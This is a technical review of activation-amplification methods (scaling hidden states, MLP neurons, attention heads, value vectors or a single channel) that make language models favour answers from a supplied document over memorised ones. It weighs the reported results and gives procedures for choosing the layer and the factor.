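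Most of these measurements concern a single token, so they suit short answers such as "French" better than long names. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, it produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures but a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%. They edited only the first step, so continuing the edit at later steps might work better.

### Low confidence as a sign that amplification will help

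Akhtar and colleagues propose a simpler test, which is to measure the probability the model gives the correct output and amplify only if it is low. Their method, Selective Neuron Amplification, finds MLP neurons that respond more strongly to a task than to neutral text and multiplies their outputs. They tried it on GPT-2 Small and Medium with twelve tasks, covering arithmetic, poetry, code and logic at three levels of difficulty. For each task they tested every combination of 24 layers, 7 neuron counts and 12 multipliers, for a total of 24,192 runs across all tasks.

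Tasks with lower initial confidence tended to gain more (Spearman rank correlation −0.762). Tasks with an initial probability below 0.07 gained 27.85% on average and up to 70.3%, while tasks above 0.10 gained less than 8%. Despite the many runs, the correlation is based on only twelve points, one per task. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.918 to −0.351, and the Pearson correlation of −0.503 is not statistically significant.

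The gains are also relative to very low initial probabilities, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.026 in arithmetic. Even a 70.3% gain on the highest of these would raise it only to 0.044, leaving more than 95% of the probability on other tokens. Dividing by the initial probability also inflates the gains on low-confidence tasks. If the edit added 0.01 to the probability in every task, the relative gains would rank in reverse order of confidence, and the Spearman correlation between confidence and relative gain would be −1.

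A sentiment classification test avoids this problem because it counts correct labels. Akhtar and colleagues asked GPT-2 Medium whether 200 reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy on the 66 reviews where the labels were nearly tied rose by up to 59.1 percentage points, with multipliers of around 12. On the 45 reviews where the model was most confident, accuracy did not change in any of 60 configurations. This fits the threshold of 1 + d/m, since a near-tie means d is small.

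But the two experiments measure "confidence" differently. The twelve tasks use the probability of the correct token, and the sentiment test uses the gap between the two labels. These measures lead to different predictions in a knowledge conflict. If the context supports "Google" but the model confidently answers "Apple", the probability of "Google" is low, so the twelve-task rule predicts a large gain. The gap between the two answers is wide, however, so the sentiment result predicts no gain.

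GPT-2 Medium has only 345 million parameters, the tasks did not test whether the model uses a supplied document, and the method multiplies selected neurons instead of the whole hidden state. The results are a reason to check whether confidence predicts gains in a larger model, but they do not establish that it does. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that the cut-offs would need to be recalibrated.

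Their finding about side effects is easier to apply here. Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons at layer 8 by 2.5 reduced poetry performance by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons at layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic, which the model had already processed at layer 8. Multiplying the whole hidden state affects every task that depends on later layers, so a trial should include tasks the edit is not meant to improve.

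### Why strength cannot replace a missing computation

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested whether amplification could make up for incomplete training. They used sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink. The name "John" appears twice, and the next word should be "Mary". In fully trained Pythia models, one attention head helps by finding the repeated name and lowering its score. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

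If the early head's output were correct but too weak, multiplying it should fix the problem. Dahiya and Blondin multiplied it by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Even at 16, accuracy reached only 36.3% in the 160-million-parameter model and 32.7% in a 410-million-parameter one. Copying the head's fully trained weights into the early models raised accuracy to 68.7% and 89.3%.

The head's attention explains the difference. In the smaller model, the trained head puts 93% of its attention on the second "John", while the early head puts less than 1% there. The early head's output is therefore almost entirely a mixture of information from other tokens, and multiplying it by 16 enlarges the mixture without changing its proportions. The component that lowers the score of "John" grows from 0.034 to only 0.54, compared with 6.22 in the trained head.

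Multiplying a hidden state has the same limitation if no attention head up to layer l has retrieved "Google". The experiment scaled a single head in barely trained models, so it can't show how often this happens in fully trained ones.

### Screening answers in a single run

Inspecting layers requires reference answers, which logs from a working system usually lack. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) offers a possible first filter that estimates context reliance from the hidden states of one ordinary run. It defines a "dark space" made up of the hidden-state directions that least affect the output matrix's scores. The Dark Matter Ratio is the length of the part of the hidden state that lies in this space, divided by the length of the whole state. A higher ratio suggests greater reliance on the context.

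To test this link, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the dark parts among tokens in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B. The share of NQ-Swap questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%, while its recall of facts without a passage fell by at most two percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a smaller drop, from 83% to 65%. The logit lens barely detects these directions, so it can miss context information that later layers would still use.

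Their detector, DarkLens, combines the ratio with a measure of how far the MLP sublayers shift the logit-lens prediction, a sign of parametric memory. Across question answering and summarisation with six models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. DarkLens mostly matched or beat ReDeEP, which needs the model's attention maps, and LUMINA, which needs an extra run with a random document.

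At this accuracy, DarkLens could help choose which answers to inspect, but its score alone would not be enough to decide whether to edit. A low reliance score does not show whether the model lost the document's answer or never retrieved it. The ratio also works best at about 80% of the model's depth, so using it to trigger an edit at a lower layer would take a second run. Kuleshova and colleagues tested DarkLens as a detector and did not use it to trigger amplification.

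### A decision procedure

1. Collect wrong answers to questions whose documents contain the right answer. Set aside refusals and correct answers in a different wording.
2. Search the prompt for each wrong answer. If it comes from another passage, improve the selection of passages. If it doesn't appear, ask the question without the document. Getting the same wrong answer again points to parametric memory.
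3. Move the relevant passage next to the question and run the model again. Errors that disappear do not need amplification.
4. For the remaining errors, apply the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. Compare the first token of the right answer with that of the model's answer at every layer. Check first that the lens reproduces the model's own predictions at the last layer. Common software returns that state already normalised, and normalising it again cut agreement from at least 96% to between 16% and 88% in Ruscio and Thompson's models.
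5. Look for a single layer at which the right answer leads in many of the errors, and estimate 1 + d/m for each. In a model with RMSNorm, multiply each logit-lens gap by the root mean square of its hidden state to recover the scores before normalisation. If no layer qualifies, or the factors are very large, choose another remedy, such as fine-tuning.
6. Make the same comparison at that layer for questions the model already answers correctly. Where a wrong answer leads, the edit may introduce an error. If the likely repairs clearly outnumber the likely losses, run the edited model on new questions.

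## Choosing which activations to multiply

A multiplier can act on the whole hidden state or on a smaller target, such as one sublayer's output, one attention head, a few neurons or a single entry of the hidden-state vector. Multiplying a smaller target changes less of the model's computation, but someone has to find that target first, usually with labelled examples. The targets below are ordered roughly from largest to smallest.

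### Hidden state, attention output or MLP output

At layer l, the three coarse edits are

- hidden state: h′ₗ = α · (hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ)
- attention output: h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + α · aₗ + m′ₗ
- MLP output: h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + α · mₗ

where m′ₗ is the MLP's write after it has read the altered sum. All three need only a layer and a factor, and they cost one multiplication per token.

Yuan and colleagues compared multiplying the hidden state, the attention output and the MLP output on CounterFact with Llama2-7B, trying several factors at each layer. Multiplying the hidden state hurt performance in the early layers but improved it in the later ones. Between layers 20 and 25, every factor they tried brought exact match to around 70%, compared with 54.32% for the unedited model in their main test. Multiplying the attention or MLP output gave scores that varied erratically from layer to layer and improved very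 little at any of them.

They explain the two failures differently. They think attention is so finely controlled that amplifying it upsets its balance and amplifies noise. The MLP stores knowledge, so multiplying its whole output amplifies all the stored knowledge by the same factor, which may make the edit meaningless.

The argument against multiplying the MLP's output would also rule out CaLE, since multiplying the hidden state also scales everything in it proportionally. Multiplying the MLP's output does have an effect, because it makes that output larger relative to the rest of the residual stream. This can help or hurt, depending on which answer the output makes more likely.

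The argument about attention is also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Multiplying the attention output leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged and enlarges all its heads equally, so the balance within the layer stays the same. Later layers read an altered stream, but this also happens when the whole hidden state is multiplied.

A simpler explanation is that the sublayer edits change too little of the residual stream. The hidden state at layer 25 is the sum of the token's embedding and 50 sublayer outputs. Multiplying it by α enlarges the whole sum, which has the same effect as dividing every later output by α. Multiplying one attention output enlarges only one of the 50, so later layers keep nearly all their influence.

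To see the difference in the two-answer example, suppose the state (2, 1) is the sum of an earlier stream (1.6, 0.9), an attention write (0.3, 0) and an MLP write (0.1, 0.1). Suppose also that all other writes, including the later (−1, 1.5), stay fixed.

| Multiplied by 5 | Final sum (Google, Apple) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2.5) | Apple |
| Attention write | (2.2, 2.5) | Apple |
| MLP write | (1.4, 2.9) | Apple |
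| Hidden state | (9, 6.5) | Google |

Multiplying the attention write would change the answer only with a factor above 6, and multiplying this MLP write would not change it with any factor. Multiplying the attention outputs of many consecutive layers at once could test this explanation. Yuan and colleagues scaled only whole components and acknowledge that selective edits within a layer might behave differently.

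For MLPs, a factor below one may be better. *ParamMute* (2025) reports a correlation between unfaithful answers and the share of active neurons in certain MLP sublayers, and it suppresses those sublayers. If an MLP's output mainly supports the memorised answer, multiplying it by 5 would worsen the conflict with the context.

### Neurons that respond to the context

Each of an MLP's several thousand neurons produces a number, its activation, and has its own output vector. The MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Scaling a few activations therefore changes only those neurons' contributions to the sum.

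IRCAN, the method of Shi and colleagues, looks for neurons through which the document raises the probability of the right answer. It records each neuron's activation for the question alone, v₀, and for the question with its document, v₁. With the document in the prompt, it then moves the activation from v₀ to v₁ in 20 small steps and measures at each step how steeply the probability P of the right answer changes. The neuron's score is

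(v₁ − v₀) × average slope of P along the path.

If the document raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 1.2 and the average slope is 0.05, the neuron's score is 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05. This means it accounts for about five percentage points of the right answer's probability. The technique, called integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole path because the slope at a single point can be misleading, for example where the probability has already levelled off.

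IRCAN discards low-scoring neurons, keeps the top 20 for each example, then selects those that appear most often across examples and multiplies their weights by a constant β. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as multiplying its activation, so the edited model runs at its normal speed. Preparing the edit is more demanding because it requires gradients and known answers. Shi and colleagues also used half of each dataset to choose the number of neurons (1 to 16) and β (2 to 20).

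The clearest gains came on MemoTrap, which asks a model to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. Accuracy rose from 24.52% to 56.08% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 20.26% to 47.76% for LLaMA-3-8B, but only from 23.24% to 24.73% for Gemma-2B. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy close to that of the unedited model, so the gains depend on which neurons are selected. Results were mixed on two multiple-choice datasets that supply misleading explanations as context. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat improved from 55.04% to 76.06% on one, while LLaMA-2-13B-Chat fell from 49.75% to 49.26% on the other.

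Amplifying only a few neurons can still damage other abilities. With IRCAN, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.72% to 36.92% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 23.12% to 12.36% for LLaMA-2-13B. Most of the benchmark scores that Shi and colleagues report changed little, and they conclude that IRCAN rarely affects general ability. The extra work of finding neurons may not lead to greater faithfulness either, since IRCAN usually scored below CaLE in Yuan and colleagues' comparison.

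### Multipliers learned by gradient descent

Stoehr and colleagues avoid choosing the target in advance, because training decides which of their many multipliers matter. At each place they multiply, the edit is

h′ = (1 + b · c) · h,

where c is a learned number and b is a switch. With b = 0 the model is unchanged, and changing b from 1 to −1 reverses the edit, so a place that grows by half under one setting shrinks by half under the other.

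The training objective has three parts:

- **Effectiveness:** the correct answer should outscore the wrong one when b = 1, and the reverse should hold when b = −1. In their conflict task the memorised capital counts as correct, so b = −1 is the setting that favours the context.
- **Faithfulness:** the probabilities of all words should stay close to those of the unedited model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. (This is a different use of the word from context-faithfulness.)
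- **Minimality:** a penalty on the size of the learned numbers pushes most of them towards zero.

The surviving multipliers are easy to interpret. In one GPT-2 XL example, they enlarged the states at the correct name, around layers 15 to 20, and shrank those at the wrong name. For the "iPhone was developed by Google" prompt in GPT-2 Small, they picked out some of the same attention heads as an earlier attribution method.

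The multipliers belong to fixed token positions, so they only work on prompts of the same length. To remove this restriction, Stoehr and colleagues also trained a dynamic version that computes each multiplier from the state h, as c = g · h/‖h‖. This is the dot product of g, a vector learned for each layer and type of activation, with h scaled to length 1. The table gives the average amount by which the wanted answer fell short, in logits summed over both directions of the switch, so zero means that the edit always worked.

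| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Dynamic multipliers | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Steering vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |

All three methods did much worse when the wording of the question changed. For a retrieval system with varied prompts, this drop matters more than the differences between the methods. Fixed multipliers did worse than steering vectors in this test, although the two performed comparably across the wider range of training settings that Stoehr and colleagues tried.

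### Attention heads

Some attention heads copy text from the prompt into the answer, which makes them an obvious target for amplification. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies these heads and links their activity to whether a model follows its input or invents an answer. They make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026), a later method that uses them.

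In *SEAL* (2025), small changes to many attention heads had a large effect on retrieval from long prompts. The experiment removed each head separately and classed it as harmful if accuracy rose or helpful if accuracy fell. Multiplying the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy from 32% to 56% on inputs of 31,000 tokens, while multiplying the helpful heads by 0.9 made accuracy fall sharply. Multiplying the harmful heads by 0.9 and the helpful ones by 1.1 worked better than the reduction alone.

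These results depend on heads keeping the same role from prompt to prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many do not. They identified the four heads in a Gemma model whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer when a single false sentence contradicted the model's knowledge. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same false claim. For two of the four heads, removal now lowered the probability. The change went from +0.13 to −0.17 for one head and from +0.11 to −0.13 for the other. An edit tuned on short sentences like the iPhone prompt could therefore make the model use a full passage less.

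Edits to several heads can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues combined edits that each helped on their own, trying to restore the memorised answer when a coherent false passage contradicted it. The answer's probability was 0.03 without any edit, 0.12 with the best single edit, 0.24 with the best three and 0.14 with the best ten. A likely reason is that editing an early head changes the stream that later heads read, so those heads no longer produce the outputs that made them good targets.

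Their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), works around this by running the model twice. The first run is unedited and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. The second adds a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's output, so the added vectors don't depend on the other edits. JuICE uses only four labelled examples to choose about five heads, and it rejects any head that hurts performance under one of the conflict types.

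A few examples with similar wording may misrepresent how a model behaves. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. Changing only the form of the question altered the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. The examples used to select heads should therefore vary in both the wording of the question and the length of the supporting text.

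A related edit changes which tokens heads attend to instead of scaling the heads' output. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) multiplies each head's highest attention score for a context token by 10 before the softmax, in three attention layers, and reports that models then switch from memorised answers to answers from the context. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token's share of attention would rise from 67% to almost 100%. This can help when a head's attention is too spread out, but if the highest score belongs to a token in the wrong passage, the edit concentrates the head's attention there. If the highest score is negative, multiplying it by 10 lowers that token's share.

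### Value vectors

An attention head computes a score s for each token it can see, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the tokens' value vectors, which carry the information it moves, in proportion to those weights. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, multiply each value vector by its own gain before the addition:

gain = 1 + γ · softplus(s), where softplus(s) = ln(1 + exp(s)).

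Softplus is close to zero for very negative scores and close to the score itself for large positive ones. With γ = 0.04, a token with a score of −5 has a gain of almost exactly 1, a score of 0 gives 1.03, a score of 5 gives 1.20 and a score of 10 gives 1.40. The method requires choosing a value for γ but no search for heads or neurons. It adds a few simple operations to each attention computation and needs no second run.

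Zhao and colleagues assume that a model in a knowledge conflict has usually found the right passage, but that its attention outputs are too weak relative to its MLP outputs. Their edit amplifies the attention outputs and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table shows exact match on NQ-Swap and the gain for a token with a score of 5.

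| γ | Gain at s = 5 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 1.00 | 60.62 | 76.11 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 62.15 | 76.85 |
| 0.04 | 1.20 | 64.54 | 77.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 64.10 | 77.46 |
| 0.08 | 1.40 | 62.80 | 76.90 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 58.40 | 73.50 |
| 0.12 | 1.60 | 52.10 | 68.20 |

The best settings add 3.92 points for the smaller model and 1.35 for the larger one. At γ = 0.12, both models score about eight points below their unedited versions, so the useful range is narrow, even though the individual multipliers look small compared with CaLE's factors of 3 and 5.

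The improvement removes about a tenth of the smaller model's errors and a seventeenth of the larger one's, so weak value vectors can explain only a minority of the failures, at least as far as this edit can repair them. The reported scores are also the highest in the sweep, so they slightly overstate the performance to expect on new questions. On MemoTrap, the larger model gained more instead, with the 70B model rising from 66.52% to 77.35% and the 8B model only from 64.40% to 65.77%. Zhao and colleagues compared their method only with the unedited model, so these figures do not show whether it beats CaLE.

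They also ran closed-book tests, in which the prompt supplies no useful document. Exact match on TriviaQA fell from 56.58 to 56.52, and accuracy on PopQA fell from 26.64 to 26.59. On TruthfulQA, one score stayed at 38.92 and the other fell from 55.64 to 55.61. Zhao and colleagues attribute this stability to low attention scores, which would keep the gains close to one when the prompt contains no relevant text. However, the heads still attend to the words of the question, possibly with high scores. The gains may instead be too small at these settings to change many answers. Measuring them during the closed-book tests would show which explanation is right.

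The raw score is also an imperfect measure of relevance. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But with γ = 0.04, adding 10 to scores of 2 and 0 raises their gains from 1.09 and 1.03 to 1.48 and 1.40. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore receive very different amplification. This is a reason to tune γ separately for each model, although the best values for the two Llama models were close.

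### A single channel, made smaller

The smallest target is a single channel, which is the same entry of the hidden state at every token. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scale one channel to address a different failure, in which models often overlook a fact in the middle of a long prompt even when they would find it at the beginning or end.

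Their search looks for a channel whose value rises or falls steadily with a token's position. They average the hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens, which removes most of the effect of particular words, and fit a smooth curve to each channel. A channel qualifies if its curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers. They keep the ten smoothest of these and try each on 100 retrieval examples with known answers. The search takes about ten minutes, compared with nearly three days to test every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model. In Mistral-7B, it selects channel 213 of 4,096.

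The published search then tests factors of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The final factors were 0 for five of the eight models, −1 for the two LLaMA-2 models, and 0.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, which is not one of the four values in the search.

The edit also applies only in the middle layers, such as 10 to 25 out of 32, and only when the model computes attention for the last token. The model recalculates the last token's query and every token's key from hidden states with the scaled channel, then uses them to compute the attention scores. The value vectors and the residual stream keep their original numbers, so the edit changes how much weight each token gets but not the information available from it.

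Shrinking this channel helps because tokens share a fixed total of attention, so the right passage can gain attention without its own score rising. Suppose that passage scores 3 for its content and 0 for its position, while the opening of the prompt scores 1 for content and 3 for position. The opening has the higher total, 4 to 3, and receives 73% of the attention the two share. If the edit halves the position part, the passage leads by 3 to 2.5 and receives 62%. If the edit reduces the position part to zero, the passage receives 88%.

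In a real model, the factor acts on both queries and keys. The part of an attention score that combines the query's content with the key's position scales with the factor, but the part that combines both positions scales with its square. A factor of −1 therefore flips the sign of the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so its overall effect is hard to predict without testing.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues also checked that the channel affects attention directly. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and lowered channel 213 by 0.3 at one pair. Attention to that pair rose sharply, whether or not the question was about it. The channel therefore biases attention toward certain positions regardless of their relevance, which explains why removing it can give relevance more influence.

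The largest gain was 15.2 percentage points, on a test where the model must retrieve one value from 140 random key-value pairs. Averaged over five positions of the correct pair, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.5% for Gemma-1.1-7B and from 50.7% to 65.9% for MPT-30B. On questions with 20 documents, the largest gain was 9.3 points. Accuracy often fell when the answer was at the beginning of the prompt, the position that the unedited models favour. LLaMA-2-13B's overall accuracy on the key-value test fell from 71.0% to 53.9%.

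The key-value test uses random keys and values that the model can't have memorised, so it measures retrieval without a knowledge conflict. Yu, Jiang and colleagues also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already solve such retrieval tests almost perfectly, which leaves little room for improvement.

Softmax and normalisation make the outcome depend on relative size, so weakening activations that compete with the context can work as well as strengthening the context itself. For example, *SEAL* uses a factor of 0.9, and Yu, Merullo and Pavlick applied a factor of −0.7 to a memory head. CaLE's amplification is also equivalent to shrinking all the later writes.

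### Comparing the targets

The right target depends on where the model loses the answer. If an intermediate layer already favours the context's answer, the whole hidden state is the best first choice, because multiplying it takes the least preparation and directly weakens the effect of later layers that reverse the answer. If attention finds the right passage but contributes too little, value vectors are a better target. If the model misses facts in the middle of long prompts, the position channel is worth testing. Neurons and heads make sense mainly when the task is stable and labelled examples cover its range of prompts.

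| Target | Edit | Needed beforehand | Cost while running | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | αh at one layer | Layer and factor | One multiplication per token | About 70% exact match on CounterFact, from 54% (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Attention or MLP output | αa or αm at one layer | Layer and factor | One multiplication per token | Erratic, with very little gain (Yuan and colleagues) |
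| Neurons | Weights times β | Known answers, gradients, tuning | None | 24.52% to 56.08% on MemoTrap; large losses in mathematics for some models (Shi and colleagues) |
| Many places at once | (1 + bc)h | Training prompts with both answers | One multiplication per place | Works on short synthetic prompts; transfers poorly to new wording (Stoehr and colleagues) |
| Attention heads | Head outputs times 0.9 or 1.1 | Effect of removing each head | Very small | 32% to 56% in long-prompt retrieval (*SEAL*) |
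| Attention heads, two runs | Add scaled outputs from the first run | Four labelled examples, tuned factors | A second run | Avoids interference between edits (Li and colleagues) |
| Value vectors | Gain of 1 + γ · softplus(s) | γ | A few operations per attention score | 60.62 to 64.54 and 76.11 to 77.46 on NQ-Swap (Zhao and colleagues) |
| One channel | Channel times 0.5 or less, in the last token's attention | Channel, layers, factor, 100 labelled examples | 7% to 45% more time with LLaMA-2-7B | Up to 15.2 points in key-value retrieval; one model lost 17.1 (Yu, Jiang and colleagues) |

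## Choosing the layer

Multiplying hidden states by the same factor can ruin a model's answers at one layer and correct many of them at another. In the Llama2-7B sweep by Yuan and colleagues, described in the previous section, the edit did harm in the early layers and helped in the later ones, most reliably between layers 20 and 25 of 32. The exact factor hardly matters within that range, so choosing the right layer is more important.

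Yuan and colleagues suggest that the deep layers respond best because they may integrate high-level features. The division rule gives a more specific explanation. The edit weakens everything that later layers write, so the best layer to edit comes after most of the useful work and before most of the harmful work.

### What the later layers still have to contribute

The Google and Apple example shows how this produces a peak. Suppose the last token's state starts at (0.1, 0.5), which slightly favours "Apple". Attention retrieves "Google" from the prompt by writing (1.5, 0), and a few more layers add (0.4, 0.5), which gives the state (2, 1) used in earlier sections. The remaining layers then add (−1, 1.5). The table shows what happens if these writes stay fixed and α is 5.

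| Where the edit happens | State there | Final sum (Google, Apple) | Normalised margin for Google | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | (1, 2.5) | −0.79 | Apple |
| Before retrieval | (0.1, 0.5) | (1.4, 4.5) | −0.93 | Apple |
| Just after retrieval | (1.6, 0.5) | (7.4, 4.5) | 0.47 | Google |
| At (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (9, 6.5) | 0.32 | Google |
| After the last layer | (1, 2.5) | (5, 12.5) | −0.79 | Apple |

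The edit works best just after retrieval, before any layer has added support for "Apple". If applied before retrieval, it makes the error worse because it weakens the write that carries "Google". It has no effect if applied after the last layer.

Measurements of real models suggest that retrieval mostly ends around the middle of the stack. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, the drop mentioned earlier in the relative size of writes near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B is especially large for attention, which does the retrieving. Skipping a single second-half layer at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later ones, except for a few layers at the very top. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing a token's hidden state past the middle of the stack had little effect.

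By the middle layers, these models seem to have collected most of the information they need from earlier tokens. From about the same depth, logit lens predictions begin to converge on the final one, and the layers mainly refine the probabilities of the next word. In a 32-layer model, an edit at layer 8 would weaken much of this collection, while an edit at layer 22 would mostly weaken the refinement. This account fits the Llama2-7B sweep, though the evidence for it comes largely from a different model working on ten mathematics problems.

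However, skipping a late layer changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one did, so an edit at layer 22 still weakens something the model uses. The edit helps only if the weakened part was doing more harm than good on the questions being asked.

### Selection with labelled examples

The most direct method is to try every layer. Yuan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the training data, with their contexts and reference answers, and keep them separate from the test questions.
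2. Fix the factor in advance.
3. Apply the edit at one layer, answer all 500 questions and record the score. Repeat for every layer except the last.
4. Keep the layer with the highest score and evaluate it on the test questions.

In symbols, with A(l, D) for the score on dataset D when the edit is at layer l,

l* = argmax over l of A(l, D_validation).

For a 32-layer model this takes 31 × 500 = 15,500 answers for a single factor.

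To find out how many examples the method needs, Yuan and colleagues repeated the layer selection on 20 random samples of each size and counted how often the most common choice came up. They concluded that 500 examples are enough for a robust choice on CounterFact. That number will not be enough everywhere, because the number needed depends on how far the best layer is ahead. If two layers differ in correctness on 5% of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about one percentage point with 500 examples, so a gap of a point or two is too small to show reliably which layer is better.

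The winning score is also biased upward, because it is the highest of 31 noisy scores. Anyone who repeats the procedure should report the score on questions that weren't used to choose the layer, as Yuan and colleagues do.

### Selection without labels

A working system often has plenty of questions and documents but no reference answers. For this case Yuan and colleagues look for the layer where the context changes the hidden state most:

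1. Run each question with its context and record the hidden state at every layer.
2. Run the same question without the context and record the states again.
3. At each layer, compute the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the context.
4. Average over all questions and choose the layer with the largest average.

With q for the question and c for the context, the rule is

l* = argmax over l of the average of KL[P(hₗ | q, c) ‖ P(hₗ | q)].

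This uses much less compute than trying the edit, because one run gives the states at every layer. For 500 questions it takes 1,000 runs, however many layers the model has, and the model doesn't need to generate any answers.

### From an upper bound to a proportionality

The quantity Yuan and colleagues want to maximise is V-usable information about the answer, which they cannot compute without knowing the answer Y. They reason that the question and context together determine the answer, so a hidden state cannot hold more information about the answer than about the question and context:

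I(hₗ; Y) ≤ I(hₗ; c, q) = I(hₗ; q) + I(hₗ; c | q).

They then write each term on the right as an average KL divergence. The term I(hₗ; q) compares the states for the question with those for an empty input. The term I(hₗ; c | q) compares the states with and without the context, as in the selection rule.

This gives an upper bound, and the layer with the highest bound need not hold the most information. For example, the divergence could be 8 at layer 30 and 7 at layer 25, while layer 30 holds 2.2 units of information about the answer and layer 25 holds 2.4. The rule would pick layer 30 even though layer 25 is better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound works in only one direction and guarantees nothing about usable information.

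They bridge the gap with measurements on CounterFact. Across layers and models, the divergence caused by the context correlated strongly with usable information about the answer, while the divergence caused by the question did not. On this basis they drop the question term and replace the inequality with a proportionality:

I(hₗ; Y) ∝ average KL[P(hₗ | q, c) ‖ P(hₗ | q)].

The selection rule works as long as usable information and divergence peak at the same layer. A strong correlation across layers is poor evidence that they do, because two curves that both rise through most of the stack will correlate wherever they peak. For example, suppose that usable information at layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 is 0.2, 1.0, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2, and the divergence is 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 0.98, but usable information peaks at layer 25 and divergence at layer 30.

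A comparison with the labelled search on CounterFact is more convincing, because the layers with the largest divergence were close to the peaks in validation score, around layers 23, 25 and 26.

The inequality and the conversion into KL divergences hold for Shannon information, but they need not hold for V-usable information. A reader of the last token's state might easily name the answer yet be unable to reconstruct the passage it came from. The usable information about the answer could then exceed the usable information about the context.

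Taken literally, Shannon's measure could not choose a layer. A language model computes its hidden states deterministically, so a given question and context produce one state at each layer. As long as different prompts produce different states, the state at every layer identifies the prompt completely, and all layers get the same score. To get scores that vary with depth, researchers must convert each state into a probability distribution, and the scores depend on how they do the conversion.

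### Computing the divergence

Yuan and colleagues specify their inputs (the question with its context, the question alone, and an empty prompt for the term they later drop) and say that they average over all the data. They don't specify which token's hidden state they use or how they turn a vector into a distribution, so two people following the published description could choose different layers.

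One option is to apply the logit lens to both states and compare the predicted next words. If the lens gives "Google" and "Apple" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the context and 0.3 and 0.7 without it, the divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53.

Another option is to apply the softmax function directly to the entries of the hidden state, but the divergence then depends on the vectors' lengths. For the states (2, 1) and (1, 2) it is 0.46. For (4, 2) and (2, 4), which point in the same directions but are twice as long, it is 1.52. Residual streams grow quickly with depth, so this calculation would favour late layers even if the context had no more influence there. The logit lens avoids the problem by normalising first, but its readings in early layers are unreliable. It would be sensible to compute both curves and distrust any peak that appears in only one.

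With either calculation, the divergence reflects every change the context makes, including changes unrelated to the answer. This weakness is hard to see on CounterFact, where the context is a single sentence that states the answer, but a passage from Natural Questions also adds names, dates and a writing style. Some evidence suggests that the divergence responds to new information in particular. In the deeper layers of the Llama models, it was larger for facts the model did not already know, with a peak at layer 25. Repeating the calculation with unrelated passages of similar length would show how much of the curve comes from just having more text in the prompt.

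### The layers each method chose

The table gives the layers Yuan and colleagues report, with the labelled choice first, the unlabelled choice second, and the model's total number of layers in brackets.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B (32) | Llama3.1-8B (32) | Llama3.2-3B (28) | Mistral-7B (32) | Gemma2-9B (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 25 / 25 | 23 / 26 | 23 / 23 | – | – |
| NQ | 26 / 26 | 28 / 25 | – | 25 / 25 | 32 / 39 |
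| NQ-Swap | 15 / 26 | 19 / 23 | – | 15 / 25 | 29 / 25 |
| SQuAD | 22 / 26 | 26 / 26 | – | 25 / 27 | 36 / 38 |
| StrategyQA | 22 / 21 | 30 / 25 | – | 22 / 30 | 35 / 36 |

The two methods agree in 5 of 19 cases, including Llama2-7B on CounterFact, where both choose layer 25. Nearly all the choices are in the upper half of the stack, but the best layer varies a good deal within that half. For Llama3.1-8B, the labelled choice ranges from layer 19 to layer 30.

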